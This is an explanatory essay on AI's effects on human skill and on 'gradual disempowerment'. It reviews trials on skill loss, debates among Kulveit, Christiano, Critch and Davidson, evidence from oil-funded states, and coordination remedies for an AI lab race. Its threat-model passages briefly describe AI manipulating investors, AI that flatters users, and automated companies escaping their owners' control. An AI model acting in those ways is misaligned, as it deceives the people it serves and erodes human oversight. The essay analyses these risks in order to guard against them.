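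Most randomized trials test people who are still learning a skill, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out. These trials can show that AI stops people from acquiring a skill, but not that experts lose one.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, adds that the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people also need to review an agent's work. The assisted group was not significantly faster, partly because some of them spent a lot of time writing questions to the AI.

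Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task averaged 39%, while those who had the AI write the code and then asked it to explain averaged 86%. These groups were very small, and people chose their own approach. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with newer coding agents, which made people more productive at building websites but left them understanding the code less well.

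Bastani and colleagues report that secondary school students who practised maths with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower in exams without it than students who had practised alone. A tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran larger trials, with 1,222 people, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and AI helped some weaker participants avoid exclusion. A second trial tested everyone without AI beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%).

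In the second trial, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Again, participants had sorted themselves into these groups. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The AI users had practiced less that day, they lost the assistant without warning, and they were paid the same for right and wrong answers. They may have stopped trying, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret the larger number of problems that AI users skipped in the first trial.

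Other experiments find no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants answered follow-up questions without AI after a problem-solving task. Those who had used AI during the task did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. The questions were about the task they had just finished, so their answers may reflect what they remembered of the AI's explanation. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these trials and concludes that they do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

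### When a lost skill no longer matters

People have given up many skills, such as long division, without regretting it. In Lambiotte's model, if b stays above 1, everyone earns more with AI than any expert could without it, so losing the skill leaves no one worse off. People may also use the time they save to learn something else. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. When AI could do only the first, and people spent all the time they saved on the second, their overall capability rose slightly, but when AI could do both, people lost both skills.

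The objection holds if the AI will remain available and affordable, and if people can tell whether its work is good without being able to do the work themselves, as someone who asks for a route can see whether they have arrived. The objection fails if people need the skill to judge the AI's work or to take over when it stops working.

The payroll firm's reviewers could lose their skill at judging work. While they catch 80% of faults, having them read changes saves the firm money whenever the error rate is above 2.5%. If they get out of practice and catch only 40%, that threshold doubles to 5%. With an agent that makes errors in 4% of changes, the firm would save money by paying skilled reviewers to read everything, but not by paying unskilled ones, so it stops. The reviewers then get no practice at all, and even a manager who later learned that each fault costs employees $2,000 would have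 nobody able to catch most faults.

A second AI system could check the first, but models often make the same mistakes. A person is a more useful check if they make different mistakes, which is less likely if they learned the job from the AI they are checking.

Taking over from a failed AI system requires enough people as well as the right skills. One firm whose system fails can hire a few experts for a week. If the systems at 100 firms fail at once, those firms all need the same experts. A firm that trains its own staff to take over pays for skills it may never need, and rivals can hire those people away.

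### Keeping people in practice

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying but pilots have to take over in an emergency. Park and colleagues report that 38% to 44% of airline pilots failed basic simulator tests of situational awareness, losing track of what the aircraft was doing. They treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of capability. This conversion is rough, because a pilot who fails one test has not lost every skill. They say pilots kept their manual skills and lost mainly the mental ones, but one of the studies they cite for this, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), reports that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills.

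The US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, similarly recommends periodic "AI-off" practice.

Park and colleagues estimate how much practice would be enough. In their simulations, with AI at 90% of expert capability, human capability settles at these levels:

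| Share of work that people must do without AI | Human capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

They recommend 20%, or one day a week, and say this preserves most of people's capability. It nearly doubles the capability that remains, but only to 0.31, so people still lose about two thirds. An AI that is sometimes unavailable has a similar effect, because people then have to do the work themselves. Capability is 0.13 with a perfectly reliable AI and 0.35 with one that is down a quarter of the time.

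These figures assume that everyone practises equally. Lambiotte's results suggest that it may be better to keep some people fully skilled, because non-users' skill has about three times as much influence as users' skill on whether a group returns. They could also teach the others. A payroll firm might have two of its ten reviewers always work without AI, instead of having all ten do so one day a week. This would slow the work by about the same amount, and the firm would have two experts when the system failed.

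Either arrangement makes the firm slower than a rival that adopts neither. An airline loses almost nothing by letting its pilots fly by hand on a quiet stretch, which may be why advice is enough for airlines. A payroll firm that does a fifth of its work without AI loses time every week, so it has more reason to wait until its rivals have to do the same.

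## When institutions stop needing people

A payroll firm that depends on skilled staff has to pay them enough to stay, and it has to listen when they threaten to leave. If it no longer needs their skills, they lose that bargaining power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they cannot function without them, and that AI could end this dependence. The result, which they call gradual disempowerment, would be that people slowly lose the ability to command resources or influence events, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

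### The argument, claim by claim

The argument begins with the claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning they broadly produce what people want, with many exceptions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that two things keep institutions serving people's interests. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives whoever runs them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content even when nobody demands it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

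The third claim is that replacing people with AI weakens their influence as both workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI does most of the work, people lose wages and the ability to strike. With less to spend, they also lose much of their influence over what firms produce.

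Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Police officers who sympathise with a crowd can refuse to fire on it, but a government with automated surveillance and weapons would need their consent less.

Ideas, too, have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and repeat much of a society's culture, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of AI systems helping to spread an idea, though the harm was small. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and models from other companies then took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

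Fourth, AI can act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people can. For example, a company that profits from an addictive app could use AI to test far more versions of it.

Changes in one part of society spread to others. A company that saves money by automating can spend some of it on lobbying against restrictions and on advertising that makes automation seem normal, and both make further automation easier.

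The final claim is that if the economy, the state and culture all drift in the same direction, people may become unable to correct any of them. In the milder version, people live comfortably but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways have more means of expression than ever but are marginal within modern states. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable. This final claim is the most speculative because it requires people to lose nearly all their influence and never recover it.

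### From wages to taxes to political leverage

The step from losing work to losing political influence is easier to judge with numbers. Imagine a country with an annual output of 100, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of firms earn 40. The government taxes both at 30%. AI then doubles output and takes over most of the work:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
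| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 54 |
| Wage earners' share of tax revenue | 60% | 10% |

Suppose citizens want a reform that would cost the government 5, and a quarter of all workers will stop work for a year if it refuses. Before AI, the strike would reduce output by a quarter and cost the government 7.5 in lost tax, so agreeing is cheaper. After AI, machines can do the strikers' work, and the government loses at most the 1.5 in tax on their wages. Refusing is now cheaper, even though the government has twice as much money to pay for the reform.

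The obvious remedy is to share the gains. If the government pays half its revenue, 30, to households that live on wages, their income after tax rises from 42 to 44. The government still has 30 to spend on everything else, as it did before, and the owners are much richer. Nobody has lost money, but 30 of the households' 44 now depends on a government decision, and workers can no longer threaten the government's income as they once could. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people rely more on the state to make up for what they have lost in the economy, just as the state has less reason to serve them.

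The example assumes that a government considers only what people add to or take from its budget. Real governments may also face elections, in which a vote counts the same however little tax the voter pays. Pensioners mostly don't work and often depend on the state for their income, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Elections may not protect people replaced by AI as well. Pensioners have allies because most workers expect to retire. A defeated government also leaves office partly because officials, police and soldiers would not help it stay, and AI could replace them too.

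No democracy has yet had a majority of citizens whose work the economy did not need, so the link between the tax base and citizens' political leverage is the weakest step in the argument. The closest evidence comes from countries whose governments rely on oil revenue.

### States funded by oil

A rentier state gets much of its money from a source such as oil exports rather than from taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as examples of governments that need less from their people and are freer to ignore them. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

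Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time instead of comparing them with each other. They found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it. Their 2011 version, with data going back to 1800, reached the same conclusion.

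*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data to argue that the effect exists but is recent. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year (in 2007 dollars), and by 1949 only four did. Most of the two centuries of data therefore contain almost no information about oil. Even in countries with oil, foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

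From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. For example, if 2% of dictatorships without oil and 1% of those with oil became democratic each year, 45% of the first group and 26% of the second would be democratic after 30 years.

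The best evidence for the argument about AI is the timing of oil's effect on democracy. Some countries had plenty of oil before 1980, but it began to hold back democracy only once their governments received the money. We would expect this if a government's source of income affects how much it needs its people.

But other things also changed around 1980. Six of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross identify as steady producers since 1960 are on the Persian Gulf, and some political scientists think that events particular to the Middle East and North Africa produced what looks like a worldwide effect. Andersen and Ross's statistical tests control for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in a given year, but not necessarily for a change that affected one region after 1980.

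In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, Ross (2013) called the evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable "robust". In a later version, Ross (2018) says that most studies are consistent with some harm from resource wealth, but that researchers disagree considerably about the causes. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that a huge oil discovery has not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics, though their study covers only that country.

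These studies are mostly about dictatorships lasting longer rather than democracies collapsing. Canada and the United States were both significant oil producers in 1960 and stayed democratic. The evidence therefore somewhat supports the claim that a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes is under less pressure to give them influence they lack. It offers much weaker support for the claim that such a government will take away influence they already have, which is what people in established democracies would have to fear from AI.

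The comparison with oil could also be misleading. An oil state still needs people to teach, nurse, farm and fight, while a state with advanced AI might need them for very little, so AI could have a larger effect. On the other hand, oil lies in the ground, where a government can seize it. AI profits depend on companies, chips and customers that may be abroad, so a government funded by them would still need other people's cooperation, though perhaps not its own workers'.

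### Why aligning each AI system may not prevent it

Much safety research tries to align each AI system with its developers or users, which means making it do what they want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could still drift away from what people want, because the users' own incentives are part of the problem. A manager may ask an agent to cut costs, a lobbyist may ask one to defeat a tax, and an official may ask one to clear a backlog of cases without involving staff. All three can get what they asked for while people in general lose influence.

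Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar drift in *What failure looks like* (2019). He worried that AI would be much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. If AI searches for whatever brings the figure down, it may find the second method, which works just as well by that measure. Investors could likewise grow richer on paper while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was having an effect.

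Christiano expected people to correct such problems for a while, until the corrections became too complex for people to design. He called this "going out with a whimper" because there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. His post describes what could happen if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that something similar could happen even if researchers succeed.

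*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, focuses on competition between companies. In its main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and power start trading mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. People enjoy cheap goods for years, and even worried board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people can no longer survive.

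Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, so the others relax theirs. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group will get there whoever is in front, even if one person wanders off for a while. Aligning or shutting down one company might therefore make little difference.

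One reply is that a company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders can be just as fast and automated as any other, so competition gives the company no reason to turn against them. This is a good reply to the fear that companies will escape their owners, but it doesn't cover the harm that companies do to each other's owners, for example through pollution. That harm can put even faithfully run companies in the same prisoner's dilemma as the payroll firms. People who own no shares have even less protection.

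### Whether good advice would be enough

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, set out the most detailed objections in a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He agrees that many of the pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe are real. But he thinks the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group with extreme power, rather than leaving everyone powerless.

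The economic objection is that people own the AI, so if machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to those people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, they could save little, because they are easily copied and competition between them would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax them. In the example above, the owners' income after tax rises from 28 to 126, which looks like a huge increase in inequality but not a loss of human control over the economy.

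In a reply to the post, Kulveit points out that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. A co-author adds that having savings stolen does less harm to someone who can still earn a wage than to someone with no other income. Kulveit also argues that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government uses it. Another commenter objects that English kings did not lose their power gradually, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne. If so, the example fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

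Davidson also expects people to notice what is happening. Leaders with access to truthful, highly capable AI would hear that their choices were leading to disaster. Only a few governments and companies would have to agree to change course, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Because the process is slow, Davidson would postpone most work on it until the problems are clearer and AI can help solve them.

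One of Kulveit's co-authors agrees that truthful advisers might be enough, but asks why today's leaders so often appoint bad advisers or listen to them. Another suggests that some people would knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI do anything afterward. If enough people did, others would have to make similar bargains to keep up. Good advice would not prevent this, just as better forecasts did not help the firms in the layoff model.

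Davidson also describes how the advice could fail. Users might prefer AI that flatters them, and companies might stop offering systems that tell the truth about the harm their products do. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still doubts the effect would be large, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

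Handing decisions to AI can also be good. People are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and Davidson compares keeping them in charge of everything to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If aligned AI would govern better, refusing to let it govern could be a serious mistake. Kulveit asks in response whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's systems serve the institution, politicians may end up approving whatever the systems recommend. If they serve the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship.

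Much depends on whether people can take back the decisions they delegate. A patient who follows a doctor's advice on everything has delegated a great deal but can still change doctors. A population that lets AI run its government keeps similar control only if it could replace the AI even if the people and companies that benefit from it objected.

Part of this dispute is about words. Kulveit uses "aligned" to describe, roughly, a system that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes without serious blunders. Davidson mostly means AI that tells people the truth and represents their interests, which would prevent many more problems. One co-author thinks safer systems may perform much worse, so competition could keep companies from using them even if researchers knew how to build them. Davidson would count that as a danger from misaligned AI, so the two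 sides disagree less on this point than it seems.

Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This figure isn't based on a model or data. It is a reason to work on the other two dangers first, but it offers little comfort to most people, who would have no more influence in a world run by a few hundred owners than in one run by nobody. However, a world run by those owners might not be an outcome nobody chose, since some of them might have aimed for it.

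### Protest and political reaction

Davidson's objections are mainly about what leaders and owners would do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out what everyone else would do. These accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as profits that pay for lobbying, but not feedback that slows it, such as lost jobs that lead to protests and new laws. They also treat the process as worldwide, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and already regulate AI differently.

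History gives some support to this. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American film and television writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine breakers were. People may even react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of very powerful AI produces a political reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

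The criticism is slightly too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the state, the economy and culture could keep each other in check, but they argue that one system can just as easily corrupt another. They also expect governments to use AI to predict and stop unrest, which fits the preference for repression in Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr's model.

The writers' strike is also weaker evidence against the argument than it seems. Strikers have power because employers need their work, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose this power later. The outcome depends on whether people react while they still have it. Suppose 20% of voters want strict limits on AI, and their share grows by five percentage points a year. A campaign for these limits needs 40% support to succeed today, and more each year as strikes lose their effect. If the required support rises by three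 points a year, the campaign succeeds after ten years, with 70%. If it rises by six points a year, the campaign never succeeds, even though its support keeps growing.

Jedlička does not estimate how likely an effective reaction is, and accepts that the machine breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that society could drift for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it. But the paper shows that the drift could branch or reverse, which makes a single smooth path to a permanent loss of power less likely.

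### Whether institutions serve people well enough now

Some critics doubt the first claim, that today's institutions broadly give people what they want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interest groups, the majority generally lost. Citizens still often got what they wanted, because they and the elites often wanted the same thing. But the finding suggests that voting gives ordinary people less influence than the word "democracy" implies.

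If institutions already serve a minority, ordinary people have less influence for AI to take away, but they also start with weaker means of resisting. The argument can still hold, because it depends only on people having some influence now and on part of that influence coming from being needed. In the discussion of Davidson's post, one of Kulveit's co-authors says that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and agrees that this protection lasts only while the economy needs people.

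Being needed has not always protected people, though. Governments have starved or killed millions of people whose work they could have used. Many societies also take care of people who will never work, out of affection, religious duty or a belief in equal rights. If these motives are strong, institutions could keep serving people long after they stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that culture and competition also shape these motives, and that a country that spends heavily on people it does not need may fall behind one that doesn't.

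### What would favour each side

The chain from wages to political leverage cannot start unless AI reduces the share of income that goes to workers, and evidence on jobs does not yet show displacement on that scale. If it does start, the following observations would help to decide between the two sides:

| Question | Evidence for gradual disempowerment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do democracies still respond to citizens once taxes on wages matter less? | They weaken elections, courts or public services more than similar countries that still rely on those taxes | They remain just as responsive |
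| Does truthful AI advice change decisions? | Leaders ignore the warnings, or companies withdraw the systems that give them | Leaders act on warnings even when this is costly |
| Do limits on AI last? | Countries with strict limits fall behind and relax them | Strict limits survive for years, and countries remain different |
| Do owners keep control? | Shareholders agree on a change but cannot get an automated company to make it | They can still replace its managers and systems |

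The first comparison would need to cover many countries, because any one democracy might weaken for other reasons. Researchers could use Andersen and Ross's method for studying oil and check whether responsiveness changes when the money starts to reach governments, rather than when the technology arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would show how much people have delegated to AI, but they would rise just as much if the AI served people well. A better measure would be how often and how quickly institutions reverse automated decisions when most of the people affected object.

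## What can stop or reverse the drift

If a firm automated a decision purely for its own reasons, its managers can take the decision back whenever they change their minds. Going back is harder if rivals would overtake the firm, or if nobody there can still do the work. The remedy has to fit whatever keeps the firm delegating:

| Why delegation continues | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|
| Other people bear much of the cost | A tax or liability that makes the firm pay it |
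| Each firm would hold back if the others did | A shared switching date, or a pledge that binds only once enough firms have joined |
| Firms are racing for a prize | A common rule that binds every competitor at once, with a way to check that they keep it |
| People have lost the skill to work without AI | Regular practice, and a working alternative to the AI system |

### What goes wrong with the wrong remedy

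Suppose a regulator asks the two payroll firms to bring back human approval on 1 March. In the coordination game this may be enough, because if both firms comply, each earns 5 instead of 3 and neither gains by refusing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm would still gain by refusing when the other complies, so neither complies, whatever date the regulator picks.

Liability can remove that temptation by making the firm pay for what employees lose from wrong payslips. The automation tax in the layoff model follows the same principle, but a regulator has to estimate the harm in advance to set it, whereas liability depends on the harm that occurs. Liability works only if employees can trace their loss to the firm and the firm can afford to pay. In a race to build advanced AI, a developer that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage, or there may be no court left to enforce payment.

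A date or liability might get engineers to read changes again, but neither quickly restores a lost skill. If the engineers now catch 40% of faults instead of 80%, three times as many get past them as before, and customers wait longer for software that is not much safer. Removing the original cause may not help either, because a group that has lost its skill may keep using AI on terms its members would have rejected when they were experts.

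Practice, in turn, does nothing to end a race, and it slows down any lab that insists on it alone.

Common rules can also be dangerous. If a rule made 100 payroll firms use the same approved system to check their agents' work, one fault in that system could make all of them miss the same errors at once. It would be safer to limit how many errors a firm may make and let each firm decide how to stay within the limit. Another danger is that when the harm falls only on outsiders, firms that write their own rule will probably make it too weak.

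Most real cases involve several of these mechanisms, so the order of the remedies matters. The payroll firms might first retrain their reviewers, then bring back human approval on a shared date, and rely on liability to stop any firm from dropping the approval step again.

### Pledges that wait for others

A firm that restores the approval step alone takes a risk, which it can avoid by promising to act only if enough others do the same. Many treaties work this way, taking effect only once a set number of countries have ratified them. In the two-firm coordination game, a firm that signs such a pledge earns 5 if its rival also signs and 3 if it doesn't. A firm that refuses earns 3 either way, so signing cannot leave it worse off.

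The prisoner's dilemma is more difficult, even if the pledge is legally binding. Suppose there are four firms, and each one that drops the approval step gains 2 and costs each of the others 1. Every firm earns 5 if all four keep the step and 4 if all four drop it. The number of signatures needed then makes a large difference:

- If the pledge binds only when all four have signed, each firm gains by signing, because refusing leaves everyone at 4. But one stubborn firm can block the whole agreement.
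- If the pledge binds once three have signed, each firm would like to be the one left out. The outsider earns 7, while the three members earn 4 each, which is no more than they had without the pledge.

One remedy is to penalize firms that stay outside the pledge. Suppose each member blocks its software from exchanging data with an outsider's, which reduces the outsider's payoff by 1.2. An outsider facing one member still gains 0.8 by dropping the approval step, but an outsider facing two members loses 0.4. Once two firms have joined, the other two do best to follow, and each of the four earns 5. The boycott turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, so a pledge that takes effect once two firms sign is enough to bring in the rest. This assumes that the boycott does little harm to its members, which may not be true if their own customers want the data.

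### Three precedents

Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967. Drivers in Norway and Finland already kept to the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic. But 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963 and gave a commission four years to prepare. Workers moved or replaced hundreds of thousands of signs, rebuilt junctions and fitted buses with doors on the other side. On the night of the switch, the authorities kept most private cars off the roads. The remaining drivers stopped at 4:50, crossed to the other side and waited until five o'clock.

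After that, the police had little need to enforce the rule, because anyone who stayed on the left would meet oncoming traffic. This is why a switching date suits a coordination game. But the referendum shows a limit of the method. People may prefer the existing arrangement because changing it is a nuisance, and then somebody needs the authority to set the date for them, which an association of payroll firms would not have.

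The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Gases called CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer wherever people release them, so each country could benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own. The treaty had several working parts:

1. It took effect in 1989, after at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's supply had ratified it.
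2. Members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped exporting to them.
3. Members also banned imports from those countries of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.
4. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once enough countries had joined, the trade measures made joining the best choice for the rest, much like the boycott among the payroll firms. By 2009, every UN member had ratified the treaty.

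The negotiators also had some luck. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

Both of these changes depended on governments. Ostrom studied communities that managed a shared resource largely by themselves, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared those that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to meet eight conditions:

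- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- Large systems have several layers of organisation.

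In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule recorded in 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting the cows. Farmers around Valencia in Spain take turns drawing water from shared canals, so each has a strong reason to make sure the one before stops on time. In both places, monitoring took little effort because people did it in the course of their own work.

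### How much a common rule could achieve

A race between AI labs resembles the ozone problem, because each lab gains from its own speed while all of them share the danger. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power, x, to making its AI more capable, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers.

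Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs choose, so a lab that slows down has more of it by the time it reaches each stage. With Gan's numbers, the takeoff period lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50%/x).

A lab that spends 50% on research takes 18 months. If it spends only half as much, it takes about 22 months, not 36.

Delay reduces the danger because safety research keeps adding knowledge, so each new level of capability arrives when the labs are better prepared for it. Gan measures the value of delay by how much one more month reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole period. (If the cumulative hazard is H, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).) The labs slow down until another month is no longer worth its cost to them. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, that cost is r, the 0.25% of value they lose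 by having to wait a month longer for their rewards. For a lab in a race, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N, the number of labs, multiplies r because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term comes from the contest, where each month of head start raises a lab's odds of beating a given rival by roughly κ, or 7.5%. The prize is a share π, or half, of everything the labs stand to gain. The total is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if that delay cuts the cumulative hazard by 33 times as much as labs under a common rule would require.

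| | Share of computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule may add 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. The reduction in risk is 27% of what the common rule would bring.

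These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are that group's judgments. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% on research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model is not evidence of whether real labs would race this fast. In a lower-risk version, the chance of catastrophe is 25% if the labs race and 3.8% under a common rule. The best common share is then 0.72%, which gives a takeoff period of about 48 months by the formula above. The rule removes 21 percentage points of risk in this version, instead of 69.

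The benefit also depends on what the labs do with the time. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down. The model assumes the danger ends when the takeoff period does. It includes only the labs' own payoffs, so it leaves out the other people who would die in a catastrophe and the patients who would wait longer for new medicines.

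Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the labs as much as a common rule does. If every lab published all its capabilities research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would feel the full effect of its work on the shared danger. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### Number of actors, verification and speed

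Agreement is easier in a race to build the most advanced AI, because only a few companies can take part. They are more like the handful of CFC producers than Sweden's drivers. Everyday delegation involves millions of firms and individuals, so liability and taxes are more promising there than agreements. Each firm can respond to a price without knowing what others have promised.

Verification is harder here than in any of the three precedents. Everyone can see which side of the road a driver uses, and CFCs show up in air samples, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running a model for customers or training a new one. Suppose three labs agree to spend 0.06% of their computing power on research, and one secretly spends 5%. Under Gan's formulas, that lab would finish after 33 months instead of 69, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to about 88%.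 To catch it, inspectors would have to notice what one chip in twenty was doing. Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain is therefore very important here.

Speed is another problem, because a treaty that governments began to negotiate at the start of the takeoff period would probably come too late. The Montreal Protocol took about 15 months to take effect after it was signed. After 15 months in Gan's race, the labs would be halfway to the final level of capability, and they would cover the second half, which carries three quarters of the danger, in the remaining three months. The inspectors, definitions and legal powers would have to exist beforehand, just as Sweden had its new road signs in place before the night of the switch.

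### What companies have tried

People inside the labs have asked for this kind of preparation. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they did not call for an immediate one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, which is useful in itself in a coordination game.

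The AI Futures Project responded with proposals for American law. It defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed. In its worked example, outside assessors estimate the risk that each company's work creates, and the government caps that risk. The group guesses this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

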